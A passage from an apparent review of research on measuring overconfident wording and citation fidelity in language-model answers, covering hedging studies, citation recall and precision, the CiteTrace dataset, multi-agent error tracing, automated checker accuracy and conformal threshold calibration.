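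Rathi and colleagues multiply this reliance rate by the error rate to estimate how often someone would accept a wrong answer that GPT-4o had worded strongly. The estimate is about 7.5% for English (66.34% × 11.26%) and 11.7% for Japanese. It assumes that people trust right and wrong answers equally, which may be too pessimistic because a real user sees the answer and might notice that it looks odd. The two rates also come from different sets of questions.

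Translating a hedge list is also risky, as the results for Japanese show. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer when it was in Japanese. A weight that suits "I think" in English would overstate how much caution a Japanese reader takes from its translation.

Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on answers with a strong marker. Counting boosters would therefore miss the wording that readers trust most. The judges that score unhedged sentences near the top of the scale better match how readers respond.

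### Wording, internal confidence and accuracy

Some researchers look for overclaiming by comparing a model's wording with its internal confidence, estimated from its probabilities or from how consistently it answers. Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked models for 200-word paragraphs on 2,500 scientific topics. They scored the wording of each sentence with Pei and Jurgens's classifier and averaged the scores over all the sentences. They measured internal confidence as the average log probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model wrote.

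Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared models with extra training on scientific text against general models, including their base models. The scientific models used slightly more certain wording, with a median of 4.869 against 4.837 on the six-point scale. But their median log probability was lower, at −0.154 against −0.125, or a typical token probability of about 86% instead of 88%. The researchers interpret this as confident language hiding internal uncertainty.

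The pattern is consistent with overclaiming but is only weak evidence of it. The models' average wording scores all lay between 4.75 and 4.91, so the classifier barely separated them, and averaging over a paragraph can hide a single overstated sentence. Token probability also mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about phrasing, since there may be several good ways to word a fact even when the model has little uncertainty about it. Abu Ahmad and colleagues say that nobody has fully validated the two measures as tests of overclaiming. Their wording score did not correlate with how many of a paragraph's claims the evidence supported.

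Gani and colleagues also found that a model's wording can stay just as assertive when its accuracy drops. They rated the assertiveness of the reasoning that models write before answering. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 76% of legal questions right, with an average assertiveness of 0.67. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it got 6% right, and its assertiveness was 0.68. The assertiveness of a larger model, QwQ-32B, did fall, from 0.62 on the legal questions to 0.55 on the exam, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 11%.

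A model's hedges might track its own confidence even if they mean little to people. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each question repeatedly and treated a sentence as confident if few of the other answers contradicted it. The average confidence behind each hedge was similar across hedges. For GPT-5, these averages varied by about 16% of their mean.

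Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. A model's choice between "likely" and "possibly" is therefore weak evidence of its confidence, though whether it hedges at all may be useful evidence.

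Ghafouri and colleagues also compared wording with internal confidence in GPT-4's explanations of whether political statements were true. They found a rank correlation of 0.3 between assertiveness and the model's own stated certainty. In their survey of readers, the correlation was close to zero, partly because they had rewritten the explanations to sound more or less assertive while the certainty behind them stayed the same.

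A claim may lack enough support even if its wording perfectly matches the model's internal confidence. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each claim in an answer its own confidence score. For GPT-4o, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.006 on trivia questions but 0.412 on questions built around popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a myth about magnesium from thousands of web pages can repeat it consistently and with high probability, and a check of the model's internal confidence will not detect the error.

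## Checking whether a cited source supports a claim

A program can catch a myth that a model repeats confidently only by comparing the answer with something outside the model, usually the source the answer cites. Researchers developed the main methods between 2021 and 2024, and current systems still use them, often with a newer model as the judge.

### The attribution standard

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A person reads a passage P and a sentence s, and considers the statement "According to P, s". The sentence is attributable to P if a typical reader would agree with that statement with the level of confidence the researchers have chosen.

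The test applies to what a sentence means in context. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The passage gives only his date of birth and the month of the album's release. A reader can work out his age from those, so the reply passes.

Their annotators first judged whether a sentence was clear without seeing the source, because people tend to forgive vague wording when they can fill in the gaps from a source. They then saw the source and answered yes only if it supported everything in the text. They were told to answer no if the text was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even slight details. A strict annotator would reject "According to the trial, magnesium improves sleep", because it omits that the trial covered only 48 people over 65 with insomnia. Even a lenient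 annotator would reject "According to the trial, you should take it every night".

The standard has two deliberate limits. It does not measure the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other metrics. Its only scores are yes and no, so a sentence with one wrong detail gets the same score as one that is entirely made up.

### Three kinds of checker

The oldest automatic approach uses an entailment classifier, a model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled according to whether one entails the other. Given the cited passage and the claim, it predicts whether the passage entails the claim. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes an automated version of Rashkin and colleagues' test that works this way. The paper also describes AttrScore, which separates claims that contradict the source from "extrapolatory" ones.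 The "extrapolatory" label describes overstatement more closely than a plain "no" does.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model for checking claims against documents. Its developers had GPT-4 write training examples with realistic but subtle factual errors. Training on these examples taught the model to check every fact in a claim and to recognise when a claim combines information from several sentences. The model has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy on the developers' benchmark at one four-hundredth of the cost.

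MiniCheck can process only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, according to *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026). A full research paper therefore has to be split into pieces first. If a crucial qualification is in a different piece from the one being checked, MiniCheck will miss it.

A developer can instead prompt a large language model to act as the judge. Many of these models can read a whole article, explain their verdicts and choose among several labels. Ding and colleagues estimate that a prompted judge costs about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers they tested, and it may give different verdicts on the same input. The accuracy of every kind of checker they tried also varied between datasets.

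### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE with two measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence. An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters makes the judgements:

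- A sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise its recall is 0.
- A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations still entail it without that passage.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0.

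The answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose an answer has two sentences and three citations. The first sentence is "In a trial of 48 older adults with insomnia, magnesium improved sleep scores more than placebo did." It cites the trial report and a news story that mentions the result but not the number or ages of the participants. The second sentence is "It is safe for everyone." It cites a health page that says magnesium is safe for most healthy adults at ordinary doses.

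| Citation | Entails its sentence alone? | Do the sentence's other citations entail it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial report | Yes | No | 1 |
| News story | No | Yes | 0 |
| Health page | No | There are none | 0 |

The first sentence has a recall of 1 and the second has 0, so the answer's citation recall is 1/2, or 50%. Its citation precision is 1/3, or 33%.

Gao and colleagues let human raters credit a citation that "partially supports" a sentence, so a rater would give the news story a 1, which would make precision 67%. They acknowledge that their classifier can't recognise partial support, which may be one reason it agreed with people less on precision (a kappa of 0.525) than on recall (0.698).

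Joining the passages lets the measures handle a sentence that needs several sources. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, for a total of 558. If each figure came from a different web page, no page alone would entail the total, and removing any page would leave the total unsupported. If the classifier could add the three running times correctly, all three citations would count as relevant.

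High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. Gao and colleagues found that a program could get almost perfect scores by copying the top search result and citing it. They rely on separate measures of fluency and correctness to catch this.

In 2023 tests on "why" and "how" questions, the cited passages fully supported only about half of the sentences that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote. Those models are obsolete, but researchers still use the measures from the tests. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) applies them to models trained to cite, and in 2026 Hirsch and colleagues called citation recall the standard measure of citation quality.

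Reporting both precision and recall shows differences that a combined score would hide. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares the citations that a Llama model wrote for its own answers with those from a small add-on model. The add-on had lower recall (54.8% against 61.4%) but higher precision (65.9% against 58.1%), and their combined scores were almost equal. Recall is more useful than precision for detecting overstatement because it falls when a sentence goes beyond its sources or has none.

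### What entailment catches and what it misses

Entailment can catch overstatement because a narrow finding doesn't entail a broad claim. A result from a trial of 48 people over 65 with insomnia doesn't entail "Magnesium improves sleep", which also covers people the trial didn't study. Nor does "is linked to" entail "causes", "may help" entail "helps", or a gain of 2 points entail a great improvement. A strict checker could therefore flag claims that overstate scope, causation, certainty or size. It could also flag advice, since a trial result alone never entails "you should".

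Checking whether a cited source supports a claim can't detect understatement, so an assistant could pass almost every check by being vague. This is because a strong statement generally entails a weaker one. For example, "Magnesium may affect sleep in some people" can follow from a trial's results even though it leaves out much of what the trial found.

A checker also treats the source's claims as true, so it will pass an answer that accurately repeats an overstated abstract or preprints like those about bixonimania, an invented disease.

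Scores become unstable when checkers must judge partial support as yes or no. In the original magnesium answer, only the first of the three sentences has a citation, and the source partly supports it. If a lenient checker accepts that sentence, the answer's recall is 1/3 and its precision is 1/1. If a strict checker rejects it, both scores are zero.

A conclusion that draws on several sources may not appear in any one of them. Suppose an answer cites one study for magnesium's benefits and another for its risks, then concludes that older people with insomnia should try it. Neither study contains that conclusion, so a program that tests each citation separately will reject it whether the reasoning is good or bad. Combining the sources helps when the conclusion only adds up figures from them, such as running times, but the magnesium recommendation also depends on how much a person values better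 sleep. Combined passages can also produce the "patchwork" support that Dey and Collomosse describe.

### CiteTrace

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked citations on a much larger scale and also rated the sources themselves. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine and law to bicycles. In March and April 2026, they put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, then downloaded the pages the answers cited. Their dataset, CiteTrace, contains 761,495 pairs of a cited page and the text that cites it.

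GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, judged each pair. It chose a fidelity label directly. For the other two scores, it classified the question and the page, and a fixed table converted those classes into scores. All three scores run from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure. On 200 samples for each judging task, the model's agreement with the majority view of three people had a kappa of about 0.8 or higher.

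| Score | What it measures | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Whether the page supports the text that cites it | 30.6% |
| Suitability | Whether this type of publisher is credible on the page's subject | 27.1% |
| Alignment | Whether the page's purpose, such as selling or informing, fits the question | 5.1% |

How suitable a source is depends on the subject. On medical topics, official bodies and peer-reviewed papers score 5, news 3, companies 2, and blogs and forums 1. On programming, forums score 5 because programmers test each other's answers there. Ten experts in each subject rated the same combinations of subject and source type, and mostly agreed with the table. The failure rate was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law or finance and 21.1% for other pages. The score depends only on the type of source, so a trial of 48 people gets the same 5 as a trial of 48,000.

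The abstract of the paper describes the 30.6% as citations that distort their sources, but the figure includes only the two lowest fidelity labels.

| Fidelity label | Meaning | Share | Counts as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (5) | The page contains the claim | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified (4) | The answer adds certainty, scope or generality | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted (3) | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
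| Misattributed (2) | The page has related content, but in a different context | 6.1% | Yes |
| Fabricated (1) | The page does not contain the claim | 24.5% | Yes |

Claims that overstate their source are labeled "Amplified", and their citations pass. Seo and colleagues explain that they fail a citation only when its source doesn't let a reader verify the claim, and that an amplified or contradicted claim still appears in the source in some form. This makes the headline figure a poor measure of overstated conclusions, though it may suit a study of whether citations are genuine. Counting every label below "Supported" as a failure would raise the rate to 38.8%.

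The magnesium answer would probably pass CiteTrace with no failures. "Magnesium improves sleep" extends a narrow finding into a broader claim, so the judge should label it "Amplified", which is a pass. The trial is a peer-reviewed medical paper, so it gets full marks for suitability. The claims about safety and nightly use have no citation, so CiteTrace doesn't score them.

The label "fabricated" can also be too harsh. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge labelled this fabricated, and a search of the page for "99.4%" found nothing. But the page gives estimates of 921,000 deaths and 146.6 million infections, which means about 99.4% survived. Rashkin and colleagues' standard allows this kind of arithmetic. Nobody knows how many of the 186,867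 "fabricated" citations are similar.

### The trade-off between faithful citations and suitable sources

The models that represented their sources most faithfully tended to choose less suitable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on fidelity in 12.3% of its citations and on suitability in 30.1%, while GPT-5 failed on fidelity in 42.3% and on suitability in 8.0%. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and 5.3% from blogs and social media. For Haiku, those shares were 12.8% and 31.8%. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Haiku repeated a fitness app's blog almost word for word. The citation scored 5 for fidelity and 1 for suitability.

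The pattern is clearest between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Google's two models failed on both measures about 30% of the time or more, so doing worse on one doesn't automatically mean doing better on the other. A blog post written in short, plain sentences may also be easier to match than a page of official statistics.

Seo and colleagues suspect that the companies' search tools matter more than the models. The company behind a model accounted for 88% of the variation between models in fidelity and 96% in suitability. But differences between models explained only about 9% of the variation in fidelity among individual citations, and less of the variation in suitability.

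Some of the difference in fidelity could come from how the researchers extracted the text. Answers from OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity place markers after cited passages, so the researchers took the two sentences before each marker. Anthropic and Google return the cited passages in separate fields. A two-sentence window can include a sentence that the source was not cited for, which would make OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity look worse.

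The researchers also lost 36.8% of the citations because they could not download the pages. They call their failure rates lower bounds, since many of the missing pages were forums and blogs. However, official and research PDFs were also missing, and including those would probably lower the suitability failure rate.

The paper claims in its abstract that up to 96% of users meet at least one misleading citation, and in its introduction that up to 90% do, but the study counted answers and had no users. The share of answers with at least one failure on any of the three scores ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode. Such a failure doesn't necessarily mislead anyone, for example when one of a dozen citations is to a blog. Long answers also have more chances to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on fidelity in only 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged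 12.7 scored citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers had at least one fidelity failure.

### Long research reports

Onweller and colleagues at PwC tested 14 models that search the web and write long cited reports. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the text. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts only 39% to 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 93.7% for topic and 47.7% for support, so a page's relevance is weak evidence that it supports the claim.

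Five of the models also appear in CiteTrace.

| Model | Fidelity failures in CiteTrace | Citations without factual support in Onweller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 61.1% |

Onweller and colleagues found more failures for every model than CiteTrace did. This is unsurprising because their judge gave a zero whenever the page contradicted the facts, lacked them or left the matter uncertain, and they also applied each citation to earlier uncited sentences. Onweller and colleagues extracted citations the same way for every company, yet the two studies rank the models almost identically. The differences in fidelity that CiteTrace found are therefore probably not due only to its extraction method.

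Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two models could search, from 2 tool calls to 150. GPT-5.4's factual support fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The paper reports the average fall as about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4's support fell by nearly four-fifths and Opus 4.6's by just over a quarter. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

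The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge, which the researchers calibrated by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. Long reports may also contain more sentences that combine several sources, and a judge that checks each sentence against one source at a time would mark those as unsupported.

### Which agent introduces the error

A research system usually divides its work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. Searchers summarize web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A caveat or citation can disappear each time one agent passes text to another.

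Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. They started with a sentence in the final report that its citations did not support, and had GPT-5 mini compare it with the material the orchestrator received. If that material supported the sentence and its citations were complete, they moved back to the agent that supplied the material and repeated the check until they found a mistake.

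| System | Citation recall of the final report | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Most common kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | Missing or incomplete citations |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | Missing or incomplete citations |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | Content that the agent's input did not support |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator usually had material that supported the sentence but failed to carry over the right citations, so low citation recall does not prove overstatement. Hirsch and colleagues call it hallucination when the input does not fully support a sentence. This would include dropping a "may" as well as inventing a statistic. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached invented figures to real sources.

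The method tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator because it works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher exaggerates a finding and the orchestrator then omits the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, but the method attributed only 14.8% of the errors in final reports to it. Many of the researcher's notes may never have reached a report, but the method could also have missed some of its mistakes because the orchestrator made later ones.

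Agents that worked on one document at a time were usually the most reliable, with mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sampled output. The part of AI-Q that summarised several search results together made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues used this to try two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. They either told the orchestrator not to use uncited information or gave it extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. Each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%, with little effect on the report's overall quality score. The standard errors were between 3 and 4 points, so chance could explain much of the gain in recall. The extracts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%.

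## How accurate automated citation checkers are

The failure rates in CiteTrace and in Onweller and colleagues' study come from automated judges, so the judges' mistakes affect those rates. Early tests of such judges against human labels looked promising. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 checked answers from Microsoft's New Bing against their sources and was right about 85% of the time. The paper cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this result, partly because New Bing itself ran on GPT-4. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven sets of human-labelled examples, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. A version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on the task scored about 80% on F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two labels. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists,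 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored around 60% at best, while guessing would score about 50%.

Those models are obsolete, but their mistakes are still informative. Li and colleagues examined 321 wrong verdicts from GPT-3.5 and found that 66% came from missing a fine detail. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that a Party leader "became a traitor" when the source said he "fell out of favor with the regime". A checker that misses this kind of difference will accept claims that overstate their sources. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen more of the evidence than the model, such as the whole web page instead of an extract. In some of these cases, GPT-3.5 may have judged its extract correctly.

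Stricter prompts barely helped. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to check every detail, it wrongly accepted fewer claims but wrongly rejected more.

### Eight scorers on the same claims

Ding and colleagues tested eight lightweight automatic scorers on 1,610 claims from four of the AttributionBench datasets. Five of the scorers measure how similar a claim and its evidence are in words or meaning, two are entailment classifiers, and one is MiniCheck. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a prompted judge on 120 claims from each dataset. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) for three of the eight scorers and for Opus 4.8.

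| Dataset | Average length of evidence | Entailment classifier | BERTScore (similarity) | MiniCheck | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 103 words | 0.904 | 0.692 | 0.884 | 0.918 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 321 words | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82 words | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| ExpertQA | 174 words | 0.565 | 0.569 | 0.577 | 0.731 |

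The entailment classifier was the best of the eight on short claims and close to useless on LFQA. It was also the best of the eight, at 0.800, on another set of long answers with shorter evidence, so answer length alone doesn't explain the drop, and long evidence may be the cause. The other entailment classifier scored 0.720 on LFQA, so the problem is specific to one model, not to entailment classifiers in general.

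A developer choosing one scorer can compare scorers by regret, which is how far a scorer's AUROC falls below that of the best scorer on the same dataset. MiniCheck had the lowest average regret, at 0.044, although it wasn't the best on any of the four datasets. Ding and colleagues also tried picking the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth, but this raised the average regret to 0.172. They would have done better using the entailment classifier on every dataset, even though it failed on LFQA. On eight further datasets, the best scorer was one of four, depending on the dataset, and the entailment classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. A developer therefore needs some human labels for the kind of answers the checker will read.

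None of the eight scored above 0.618 on ExpertQA. Opus 4.8 scored 0.731, but it returned no usable score for 15% of the claims across the four datasets. Giving those claims a neutral score of 0.5 lowers its ExpertQA result to 0.708. The labels may explain some of the difficulty, if annotators relied on parts of a page that the scorers never received.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 of the claims. Their kappa was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the human labels. The models may make the same mistakes, or they may have read the evidence more carefully than the annotators did, so their agreement doesn't show that their labels are correct.

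### Disagreement among people

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of the checkers' apparent errors are human errors. In the study, GPT-4o and trained assessors judged whether passages gave full, partial or no support to sentences in answers from 45 systems in a 2024 competition. On the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that the assessors labelled from scratch, they agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time. Given how often each side used each label, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.33.

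The researchers then had another person judge 537 of the cases where GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed. For the pairs originally labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first assessor 31% of the time. Assessors had sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, or apparently relied on what they already knew. A checker's score against a single set of human labels can therefore understate its accuracy. These results don't show that GPT-4o is the better judge overall, because the sample contained only disputed cases and one person rejudged them.

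When assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, the match rate rose to 72%. The different topics may explain part of the rise, but some assessors probably deferred to the label they saw. Validating a checker this way will overstate how well it agrees with human judgment.

In practice, how closely people agree with each other limits how closely any checker can match their judgments. Three studies report both agreement among people and agreement between people and checkers: *FACTUM* (2026), which studies citations in long answers; *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which studies a university's policy chatbot; and the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues.

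| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between checker and people |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| *FACTUM* | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Farinas and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.40 |

In the first two studies, the checkers agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. In the third, people agreed with each other but the checker still did badly, so human disagreement doesn't explain its poor performance. The samples are small, at 70, 100 and 39 items, and the third study's kappas count near misses as partial agreement.

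Several other studies report good agreement with human labels. *Peerify*, which checks claims in peer reviews, reports a kappa of 0.87 between its automated labels and its annotators' consensus. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports 0.82 between a model judge and a legal expert on Chinese research reports, and *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports 0.71 on 200 statements that its own authors labelled. Agreement may be somewhat lower in everyday use, partly because consensus labels remove some of the disagreement that a lone reader would show.

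People disagree most about partial support. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of systems that recommend products in conversation, three annotators checked claims, and in 32% of pairwise comparisons one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". *Peerify* found that its automated labels also differed from human labels mainly over where partial support begins. Overstated claims tend to be among these disputed cases because their sources often contain a weaker version of the same statement.

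In one example from Thakur and colleagues, an answer said that the age difference between Taylor Swift and Jake Gyllenhaal was "a significant factor in their breakup". The cited passage reported that he could feel the age difference and that she was inexperienced. The assessor called this full support, while GPT-4o called it partial. GPT-4o's verdict seems better here, because someone can feel an age difference without breaking up over it. Overall, though, GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. It labelled 18% of the pairs "no support", compared with 35% for the assessors.

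A checker may be useful for finding suspect claims even if it can't identify exactly what is wrong with them. *GANDR* (2026) tested a tool for legal answers against two annotators with legal training. The tool caught 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were right. But when it had to choose one of four verdicts, it matched the annotators only 45.8% of the time. A lawyer could use its flags to decide which sentences to reread, but couldn't rely on its labels to distinguish partly supported claims from unsupported ones.

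Average scores can hide these mistakes. The checker used by Farinas and colleagues gave an average support score of 1.667 out of 2, close to the human average of 1.632, but it agreed with people on only 28 of 39 answers. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked the competing systems in much the same order as people did, although it often disagreed with them on single sentences. A checker can therefore be good enough to compare two assistants but unreliable for identifying which sentence in an answer is wrong.

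Many benchmarks for long reports check whether their automated judge prefers the same reports as people do, instead of testing its citation verdicts directly. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that this comparison works best for ranking whole systems, and that people need to label citation support separately to validate a citation score.

### Five checkers on the same answers

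Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured how much the choice of checker affects the reported rate of unsupported citations. They ran four open models, alone and inside two systems that write cited summaries of research, then gave the same answers to five checkers. The most lenient was AttrScore-3B, a small model from the 2023 study that tested GPT-4 on New Bing's answers, and the strictest was an entailment classifier. The rates ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and on the same outputs the highest rate was three to six times the lowest.

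The checkers also flagged different citations. Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 cited sentences. Their percentages imply that AttrScore-3B flagged 13 sentences, GPT-4o flagged 20 and the entailment classifier flagged 53. They measure agreement on flags like this:

agreement on flags = 2 × (sentences both flag) / (flags from A + flags from B)

AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o had 5 flags in common, so their agreement on flags was 10/33, or 0.30. The other two pairs scored 0.27 and 0.30. Agreement on which citations were supported was 0.90 to 0.96, but high agreement is easy to achieve when each checker passes most citations. The figures for flags are rough because there were so few flags. For AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o, the 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.50.

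Goo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different cut-offs, but the checkers must also rank the citations differently. If they ranked the sentences in the same order and differed only in strictness, the 20 sentences GPT-4o flagged would include all 13 that AttrScore-3B flagged, but they include only 5.

Raw agreement would hide most of this, since AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 92.3% of the sentences. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost every item has the same label. In *SimInter*, two annotators agreed 93.3% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.20. When faults are rare, agreement on which items to flag is more informative than either measure.

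### Why a reported rate can be far from the true one

Goo and colleagues tested the five checkers on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels. GPT-4o passed 46% of the supported claims and flagged 92% of the unsupported ones. AttrScore-3B passed 90% of the supported claims and flagged 54% of the unsupported ones. The researchers treat "supported" as the label to find, so they call the share of supported claims passed "recall" and the share of unsupported claims flagged "specificity". These names swap when the aim is to find unsupported claims.

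Suppose an assistant's answers contain 1,000 citations, of which 100 are unsupported, and the checkers make errors at the same rates as on SciFact.

| | GPT-4o | AttrScore-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citations flagged, out of 100 | 92 | 54 |
| Supported citations flagged by mistake, out of 900 | 486 | 90 |
| Total flags | 578 | 144 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 38% |
| Reported unsupported-citation rate | 57.8% | 14.4% |
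| Distance from the true rate of 10% | 47.8 points too high | 4.4 points too high |

GPT-4o catches almost every bad citation, but five out of six of its flags are wrong because there are so many sound citations for it to misjudge. AttrScore-3B misses 46 of the 100 bad citations, but its estimate of the share that are bad is much closer to the truth than GPT-4o's, partly because its 90 false flags more than offset the misses. If 300 of the 1,000 citations were unsupported, AttrScore-3B would report 23.2% instead of 30%.

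This effect is hard to see on benchmarks with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, such as AttributionBench. With 500 of each, GPT-4o would raise 460 correct flags and 270 false ones, so 63% of its flags would be right.

In principle, anyone who knows a checker's error rates can correct the rate it reports:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

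For GPT-4o, that is (57.8 − 54) / (92 − 54), or 10%. For AttrScore-3B, it is (14.4 − 10) / (54 − 10), also 10%.

However, the correction fails on the real answers. GPT-4o flagged only 6.7% of the 300 sentences, which gives a true rate of about −124% under the formula. AttrScore-3B flagged 4.3%, which gives −13%. Since a rate can't be negative, the error rates from SciFact must not apply to these answers. GPT-4o was clearly much less strict on them than on SciFact. The invented example shows that false flags can far outnumber real ones, but not how many false flags GPT-4o would raise in practice.

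For the same reason, it is hard to tell which of the published rates, from about 3% to about 18%, is most accurate. Goo and colleagues think much of the increase comes from strict checkers rejecting sound citations, as those checkers did on SciFact. That is plausible, but they don't report human labels for the 300 sentences, which would settle the question.

### Setting a threshold that limits missed citations

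A checker's built-in cut-off may suit one kind of text but not another, so Goo and colleagues choose the cut-off using human-labelled examples. They use split-conformal calibration, a statistical method that limits how many unsupported citations the checker misses. The checker must score each citation, with low scores meaning that support is unlikely.

1. Collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported, and have the checker score them.
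2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of unsupported citations to miss. For a 90% catch rate, α is 0.1.
4. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag every new citation that scores at or below it.

The proof relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that all orderings are equally likely when the n labelled citations and a new unsupported citation are ranked by score. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. If it takes one of the lowest k places, it is at or below the threshold and the checker flags it. The chance of that is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only raise this chance, since the checker also flags a score equal to the threshold.

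With 25 labelled citations and a 90% target, (25 + 1) × 0.9 is 23.4, which rounds up to k = 24. The threshold is therefore the second-highest of the 25 scores, and the chance of catching a new unsupported citation is at least 24/26, or 92.3%. In simulations, Goo and colleagues caught 92.2%, but only 84.8% when they used the 90th percentile of the 25 scores without the correction. A 90% target needs at least nine labelled citations and a 99% target needs at least 99. With fewer, k is larger than the number of labelled citations, so none of their scores can serve as the threshold.

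The proof doesn't require an accurate checker or any particular pattern of scores. But the guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of labelled citations, so the threshold from any one set can catch less than the target.

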